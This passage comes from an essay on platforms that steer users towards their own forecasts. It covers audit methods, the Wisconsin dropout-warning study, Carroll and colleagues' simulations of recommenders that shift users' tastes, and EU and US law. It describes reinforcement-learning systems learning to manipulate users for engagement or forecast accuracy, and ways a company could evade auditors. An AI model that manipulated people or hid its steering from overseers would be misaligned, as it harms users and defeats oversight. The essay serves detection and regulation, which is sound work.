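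Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the forecast depends only on the recorded traits, an auditor can't determine its effect from the records without further assumptions. To simulate what happens when an analyst ignores this, the researchers used census data on incomes to create 200,000 records in which they chose how much the forecasts affected outcomes. A model that used the forecasts as an input attributed the whole outcome to them, and it predicted less well under a new forecasting model than one trained without them. An auditor who made this mistake could accuse an honest company of steering, because accurate forecasts match outcomes whether or not they influence them.

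Adding a random amount to each forecast solves the problem. Suppose the company's system adds or subtracts 3 at random, so some drivers who used their phones 20 times an hour last week get a forecast of 33 and others get 27. If the company moves them halfway to their forecasts, the first group averages 26.5 and the second 23.5. If it doesn't steer them, the two groups behave alike. The random number can't affect the drivers in any other way, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the forecast. In the simulations, even a small amount of randomness was enough.

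An analyst can also measure a forecast's effect when the forecast comes in categories. Suppose the company labels drivers as high-risk if their score is above 70 and low-risk otherwise. Drivers scoring 69 and 71 are almost the same, so a sudden jump in behaviour at 70 probably comes from the label. This method, called *regression discontinuity*, estimates the label's effect on drivers near the cut-off. To apply the result to other drivers, the analyst has to assume that the label's effect doesn't depend on a driver's traits.

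Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found an exception for ordinary continuous forecasts. If the forecasts follow a more complicated pattern than the behaviour would by itself, traces of that pattern in the outcomes can reveal the forecasts' influence. For example, if phone use would naturally rise in a straight line with past use but the forecasts follow a curve, a similar curve in the outcomes suggests steering, provided the analyst is right that the natural relationship is a straight line.

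These methods were not designed to catch a company that hides what it is doing. They work only if the random number or category is part of the forecast that the company steers towards. If the company gives the regulator rounded scores but steers drivers towards the exact ones, there will be no jump at the cut-off.

An insurer could test for steering without seeing any records. It would add or subtract 3 from each forecast at random and tell the company that it will judge accuracy against the altered forecasts. Because the changes are random, drivers' behavior would follow them only if the company were steering it. With the drivers in the example, fewer than 50 in each group should be enough to detect a company that moves them halfway to the altered forecasts. A company that suspected a test could ignore the altered forecasts. The test might also cause some drivers to use their phones more,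 which would be hard to justify.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues make two further assumptions that could fail on a platform. The first is that one person's forecast doesn't affect anyone else, which may be false when users see each other's posts. The second is that forecasts change outcomes but not the traits that go into the model. This may be false if the company pushes drivers every week, because last week's phone use is then partly the result of a push.

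### A test in Wisconsin schools

Wisconsin's dropout warnings were a real case where this kind of method could be used. From 2012 the state's education department gave schools a score estimating each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It also labelled each student low, moderate or high risk. A student was high-risk if the score was below 78.5% even after the department added a margin for error, usually about three percentage points.

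A high-risk label is meant to prompt a school to help the student graduate, which would make the prediction wrong. Perdomo and colleagues therefore compared students within one percentage point on either side of each cut-off, in districts that used the system.

| Change of label | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval | Students compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
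| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both estimates suggest that the warnings helped, but both are also compatible with no effect. The state had scores and outcomes for about 215,000 students, but fewer than 1% could be used to estimate the effect of a high-risk label. A regulator looking for a small push at a cut-off would face the same shortage of usable cases. The result provides some evidence against a large self-fulfilling effect, because the interval makes it unlikely that a high-risk label reduced graduation by more than about two points near the cut-off.

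The Wisconsin figures also show that accuracy alone reveals little. Scores consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating, as they would if the warnings had worked. But White students with scores of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. A five-point effect could not explain that 45-point gap unless the help worked far better for students well below the cut-off. The model probably just underestimated how many students would graduate, although it ranked them fairly well.

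It had also ranked students less accurately than its developer expected. A student who graduated had an 80% chance of having a higher score than one who did not, compared with an early estimate of 86%. Helpful warnings could have caused this gap, but so could an overly optimistic early estimate.

Perdomo and colleagues could not tell which kinds of help worked. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the system ran until 2023, but the state gave schools no fixed instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. A regulator investigating a platform would need a record of what the platform did to each user, as well as the forecasts and outcomes. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a commercial platform's forecasts.

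### What outsiders can see

Outside researchers can rarely get such records. Greene, Martens and Shmueli say researchers usually see only what users post publicly. They lack data on *machine behaviour*, meaning the posts, adverts and notifications the platform's systems selected for each person. They also don't know how those systems work, including which data they use, which actions they can take and which outcomes they are set to optimise.

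In 2018 Martens and his co-workers collected the Facebook "likes" of more than 6,500 people in Flanders, with their consent, to study political preferences. Reviewers' comments raised further questions, but in August that year Facebook stopped giving the researchers access to this data, so they couldn't extend the study. Greene and colleagues describe a New York University project that collected the adverts shown to 6,500 Facebook volunteers. Facebook obstructed it even though the volunteers had agreed to take part.

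A browser extension can record what a platform shows volunteers, as a Chrome extension did in the search experiment, but it can't record a forecast that stays on the platform's servers. Even a platform's own staff may not know how the whole system works. YouTube's data scientists, quoted by Greene and colleagues, wrote that their recommendation system contained several components they did not control.

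Greene and colleagues think that access to a platform's code would be impractical and probably wouldn't help much. They would rather know the purpose of each intervention, which users it affects, what the platform records, and how the intervention connects to other systems, such as those that make predictions. These connections matter most for detecting predict-then-modify, because a system that chooses notifications can't steer people towards forecasts it never receives. An investigator would want to know whether the system receives them and, if so, why.

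In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives regulators and some researchers a legal right to request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can demand data to check whether a company is complying with the Act, and can require it to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request non-public data if they need it to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. The detailed rules for these researchers' requests took effect on 29 October 2025, so by late 2026 researchers had been able to use them for only about a year.

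In principle, a researcher could use this right to request forecasts and notification logs for a sample of users. But an insurer that suspects it has bought misleading scores can't use the researchers' route for a commercial dispute, and a ride-sharing company may be too small to be covered. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if providing the data would expose trade secrets. If the platform never kept its original forecasts, researchers couldn't compare them with what users later did.

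## What could prevent it?

The most direct way to prevent a predict-then-modify strategy is to keep forecasts away from any system that acts on the people they describe. This takes few resources, but the platform has to be willing to do it. Existing laws in the EU and the United States would probably prohibit some harmful versions of the strategy, though none specifically forbids steering people towards a forecast.

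### Training a recommender not to change its users

Carroll and colleagues proposed a four-step method that a platform could use before releasing a new recommender, to find out how the recommender would change users and to train it to avoid unwanted changes.

1. *Learn how preferences change.* The platform takes its records of what it offered each user and what she chose. It trains a model to estimate her preferences at each moment from her history, and tests the estimates by whether they predict her next choice.
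2. *Simulate the new recommender.* The recommender offers a list of items, the model guesses which one the user would choose, and the platform adds that choice to her history and estimates her preferences again. Repeating this many times shows where the recommender would take her.
3. *Define safe shifts.* The platform lists some changes in preferences that it trusts to be harmless.
4. *Penalise departures.* During training, the recommender loses reward when it moves users away from the safe shifts.

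The third step needs a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues tried two. In one, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they change as they would if a recommender picked items at random. The researchers call these changes *natural preference shifts*.

To measure a departure from the baseline, they ask how much the items a user chose would have been worth to her if her preferences had followed the safe path:

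$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item she chose at step $t$, $u_t$ is her preferences after the recommender has influenced them, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is her preferences on the safe path. The product $x \cdot u$ is the value of item $x$ to someone with preferences $u$. The distance is large if she now enjoys items she would not have enjoyed on the safe path.

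Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle, all starting near 130°. They made users' choices more consistent around 80° and 270° than at nearby directions, so that a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' tastes to where their choices were more predictable. They trained the preference model on 7,500 sessions of ten choices each.

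The study compared recommenders that maximised only the next reward (short-horizon) with others that maximised reward over the whole session (long-horizon). The penalised versions gave equal weight to how well the chosen items suited the user's current tastes, her starting tastes, and the tastes she would have had with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Value to current tastes (engagement) | Value to starting tastes | Value to tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
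|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but judged by users' initial preferences, the items they chose had no value on average. The penalty largely corrected this. The penalised long-horizon system got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it would matter to a platform funded by advertising.

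These figures come from training directly on the simulated users, with full knowledge of how their tastes change. A real platform would have only its learned model. When the researchers trained the long-horizon recommenders on the learned model instead, the penalised one still scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model ranked the systems correctly, but it rated the unpenalised recommender, the worst of them, at 7.17. This was more than twice its true score and made it look much safer than it was.

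Carroll and colleagues used simulated preferences because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. They took the rule for how tastes change from an economic theory in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to have. They also assumed that the platform knows how preferences turn into choices, although the model still did fairly well when this assumption was slightly wrong. They set up the simulation so that a long-horizon system would manipulate its users. They warn that real users probably change in more complicated ways, which might take far more data to learn.

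### Which changes are unwanted?

Neither baseline is satisfactory. Holding people to their starting preferences treats all change as suspect, including a teenager's growing interest in politics or a widower's new interest in cooking. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and don't want a system that actively tries to keep people the same.

The other baseline would ideally be how someone's tastes would develop if she could see everything available and choose freely. Random recommendations are a practical substitute, but they still depend on what the platform stocks. If nine-tenths of the videos on a site are celebrity gossip, a random feed is mostly gossip, and the change in taste it causes is hardly natural. In the simulation, users' tastes also drifted under random recommendations, towards the region opposite the one the ordinary recommenders pushed them to.

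Choosing the starting point is also difficult for people who have used a platform for years, because their current preferences may already reflect its influence. Carroll and colleagues suggest estimating users' earlier preferences from their later choices and starting the simulation from those estimates. They accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

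The baseline is easier to choose for a predict-then-modify strategy. The concern is whether the forecast affects how the platform treats people, so the natural comparison is the same platform choosing its notifications without the forecast. A holdout group whose notifications are chosen this way provides that comparison. The usual notifications may still be bad for drivers, but the comparison isolates the changes made only to make the forecast look accurate.

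Even with a good baseline, a penalty only reduces how far the system pushes people towards its forecast. Suppose the ride-sharing company has forecast 30 phone uses an hour for drivers who would otherwise average 20. Its system minimises the squared gap between the drivers' average and the forecast, plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared gap between their average and 20. (This example is not from Carroll and colleagues.) With $\lambda = 1$, the system pushes the average to 25. If the noise is 25 as before, the expected error falls from 125 to 50, so the company still gets most of the benefit. With $\lambda = 9$, the system pushes the average to 21 and the error is 106. The company chooses $\lambda$, so if it wanted to push its drivers, it would choose a small value or zero.

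### Three simpler measures

The company could instead leave prediction error out of the reward for any system that acts on drivers. This would prevent a data science team from rewarding a system for matching earlier forecasts. It would also be easy to check, because the reward is usually a few lines of code.

The rule has to cover how the company selects systems as well as how it trains them. If the company keeps whichever version of the notification system makes the forecasts look most accurate, it is still selecting for low prediction error. Staff could also get round the rule by rewarding something closely related to forecast accuracy, such as "consistent use", or by writing instructions for the notifications by hand. And a system rewarded only for engagement may still distract drivers, even though its reward doesn't depend on any forecast.

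Another measure is to separate the people and software that make forecasts from those that influence users. In the earlier notation, the company chooses notifications by a rule $h(\hat y, x)$, based on the forecast and the driver's recorded traits. The separation removes the forecast from this rule, leaving $h(x)$, so the notification system no longer has a target for each driver.

This barrier only needs to keep the forecasts from the notification team. The forecasters can safely know which notifications the company usually sends, and this helps them predict how drivers will behave under normal conditions.

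Separating the forecasting team from the notification team is less effective if both have the same data, because the notification team could train a similar model on the recorded traits and get nearly the same forecasts. It would have little reason to do so unless its managers gave it a share of the income from selling forecasts or otherwise rewarded it for their accuracy. Separation therefore has to cover bonuses and targets as well as files.

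For some products, separating prediction from intervention is impossible or would defeat the purpose. A video site predicts what a visitor will watch in order to decide what to show her, so the prediction and the intervention are the same step. A school needs to see a model's forecast of which pupils will drop out so that it can help them. A sensible rule would let the school act on the forecast but bar the model's supplier from doing so, at least until the school has finished testing the forecast's accuracy.

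The last measure, short-horizon training, gives a system less incentive to annoy or mislead people now to benefit later, as Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulated news recommender did. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-horizon recommender influenced people in the same way as the long-horizon one, but much less.

Short-horizon training would do little to stop the ride-sharing company, though it is more useful against gradual changes in taste. A notification can bring a driver closer to her forecast within minutes, so the system gets its reward immediately and does not have to plan ahead. Krueger and colleagues also found that a system trained to maximize only the next reward can still learn to change its surroundings, and their remedy, context swapping, failed on a simulated news site.

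### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The measures described so far depend on platforms choosing to restrain themselves. The EU's AI Act instead restricts some manipulation by law. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban started to apply on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on it the same month, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

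The ban applies only to AI systems. A reinforcement-learning system that chooses notifications would clearly count as one. If an employee wrote a fixed rule that sends a notification whenever a driver falls below her forecast, the company could argue that the rule is ordinary software, because the Act's definition leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the rest of the ban into three elements, and a regulator has to prove all of them.

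The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Drivers can see the notifications, so they aren't subliminal in the usual sense. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or other weaknesses that make people easier to influence. A plain message about a nearby passenger probably doesn't qualify, but alarming messages about lost income might if the system had learned to send them to tired drivers. Hiding the reason for a message could support a claim of deception, but companies rarely explain why they send notifications, so a regulator would probably need more than that.

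The technique must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means that it seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. If the company's code rewards the system for bringing drivers' behaviour closer to a forecast, that is strong evidence of an objective, and comparison with a holdout group could show the effect. The company could reply that a driver who glances at her phone has made an ordinary choice, which she already makes twenty times an hour.

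Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Crashes count, and the ban covers harm to other people, such as a pedestrian the driver hits. But a regulator would have to show that ten extra glances an hour made such harm reasonably likely, and the drivers whose phone use the company reduced would have suffered no harm. The example of a platform showing gloomy posts to people it has predicted will become depressed fits this element better, because the platform is trying to cause the harm. A charity website that nudges gifts towards its forecasts would almost certainly be outside the ban.

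Commentators disagree about what the company must have intended. Privacy World reads the guidelines as requiring the provider or user of a manipulative system to intend significant harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even without any intention to manipulate. The Act's wording favours the second reading, because an effect alone satisfies the distortion element and recital 29 states that intent to cause significant harm is not necessary. This matters for reinforcement learning, where a system may learn a manipulative tactic that nobody planned. Future of Privacy Forum nevertheless considers the threshold for the ban high and some of its conditions highly subjective.

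### Platform and data-protection rules

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't require proof of significant harm. But the Act may not cover the ride-sharing company. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that Uber's service connecting non-professional drivers with passengers was a transport service, so a similar company could argue that it isn't an online platform.

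The Act is much better suited to a social network that sells forecasts, which must describe the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions. If its feed steered people towards their forecasts, the forecasts would be one of those parameters, and an honest description would reveal the scheme. Very large platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. A user who chose it would be harder to steer through the feed, though the platform could still send her notifications.

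Very large platforms also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public health and elections. According to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*, the Commission preliminarily found in July 2026 that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may breach the Act. That case concerns addictive design, not forecasts, but it shows that the Commission is willing to treat the timing and selection of content as a legal matter. A trial on a few thousand users, designed to impress one customer, would probably be too small to count as a systemic risk.

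The EU's 2024 directive on platform work is less well known but may be more useful for the drivers. It forbids companies that organise work through an app to use automated monitoring or decision-making in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health and safety. A system that tracks drivers' phone use and then distracts them seems clearly to break this rule. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so nobody yet knows how courts will apply it.

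The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the driver some rights over her score. She can ask what data the company holds about her, and the company needs a lawful basis for selling her score to an insurer. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply when an insurer relies heavily on a risk score.

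None of this does much about the notifications. A single notification is unlikely to count as a decision with serious effects, and the driver's right to correct wrong data doesn't help because the log of her phone use is accurate. Greene and colleagues argue that data-protection law doesn't adequately address the dangers they see in personalisation by reinforcement learning, including changes to people's behaviour without their consent. The GDPR mainly governs how companies handle personal information, but the harm in this strategy comes from how the company changes people's behaviour.

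Greene and colleagues also suggest that researchers study these systems with simulators, which would reduce the need for personal data and experiments on live users. That would make research safer, but a simulator can't replace the week of steering in the driver story, because the insurer is checking what real drivers do.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. As of 4 December, the proposal still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that there is no timetable yet. Under the current draft, the act would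 apply 12 months after coming into force, if the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares the draft act with the Digital Services Act. Article 10 of the draft would ban deceptive and manipulative interfaces in similar words, but it would apply to every business that has an online interface and deals with consumers, and would cover practices that the Digital Services Act leaves to consumer law. The Commission could investigate the most widespread infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

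Two details of the draft EU Digital Fairness Act would help against a predict-then-modify strategy. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the draft treats continuing to use a service as a *transactional decision*, which consumer law protects. A company therefore could not defend itself by saying that it only got people to use an app more and never sold them anything. Jones Day explains that the draft also keeps the right of consumers, organisations and competitors to bring their own claims, so an honest company that lost a contract to a rival might be able to sue over how the rival treats its users.

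The draft covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, though, and someone who drives for a living is not acting as a consumer. The draft would fit better if the app were a navigation app for private motorists. It also doesn't protect the insurer, which buys the scores as a business.

Consumers would get the right to turn off notifications that are not directly related to what they are doing on the service. A motorist who did so would remove one of the app's main ways to influence her. But she would need to know she had a reason to do it, and the strategy works by keeping that reason from her. Critics make the same objection to the treatment of addictive design in general. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online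 scams* quotes the Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt, whose group wants addictive features to stay off until a user agrees to them, and recommendations to be non-personalised by default.

The proposal is also narrower on personalisation than the preferred option in the Commission's own impact assessment, which, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, included a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. The draft bans adverts based on profiling only if the business is reasonably certain that the person is a minor, or if it uses sensitive data such as health records. A platform that had worked out when an ordinary adult was easiest to influence could use that knowledge to target adverts without breaking that rule.

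### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The main U.S. federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC used it in the General Motors case described earlier. The law applies whether or not a company uses AI.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The driver story fits this test quite well. Distracting drivers risks serious injury, they can't avoid a scheme they don't know about, and a misleading accuracy figure benefits neither them nor competition. The hardest part would be proving that the extra notifications made injury likely.

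US consumer protection law may also cover working drivers, whom EU consumer law probably would not cover. In 2017 Uber paid $20 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled prospective drivers about their earnings.

A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to her decision. The company might deceive drivers if it told them it sent notifications only to help them find passengers. It would more obviously deceive the insurer, because the accuracy figure would be true of the trial but the company would have left out the fact that explained it. The FTC has sometimes protected businesses as well as individuals, but a large insurer would be more likely to bring its own suit for misrepresentation.

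People can't sue under Section 5, so a driver would depend on the FTC or on state consumer laws, many of which allow private claims. No court or regulator appears to have applied any of these rules to a platform that steered users towards its own forecasts.

### What a contract can add

Without waiting for a regulator, the insurer, as the customer, could require the company to disclose everything it did to influence the scored drivers between making the forecasts and measuring the results. Because every app sends notifications, the company should have to not only list them but also say whether any person or system that chose them had access to the forecasts or to numbers calculated from them. The insurer would need the right to inspect the logs, a holdout group to check what the logs show, and compensation if the company had lied.

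Such terms would not be unusual. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission expects companies that supply AI systems to write contracts that bar their customers from prohibited uses. Here, the customer would restrict the supplier instead.

Accuracy guarantees, a common kind of contract term, could make the problem worse. Suppose the insurer gets a refund if the average squared error for its drivers goes above 50 in any month. The company's scores have an error of 125 when it doesn't steer drivers, so it has a reason to keep steering every driver it scores for as long as the contract lasts. The insurer should instead tie the refund to the error among randomly chosen drivers whom the company doesn't steer. The company would then have to make better forecasts to avoid paying refunds, unless it secretly steered those drivers too.

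A contract protects the insurer much better than the drivers. The insurer can negotiate, refuse to buy and claim its money back, but the drivers are not parties to the deal and may never hear of it. If the company breaks its promise, the insurer gets compensation, even if the extra notifications caused a driver to crash. An insurer can also profit from risky drivers if their scores are accurate, so it might waive its rights after learning of the steering, or even pay the company to continue.

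The insurer could partly protect drivers by having the company promise not to steer them and letting drivers enforce that promise themselves, as many legal systems permit. But the insurer would have to bargain for this on behalf of people who are not paying for the scores, and it would gain little.
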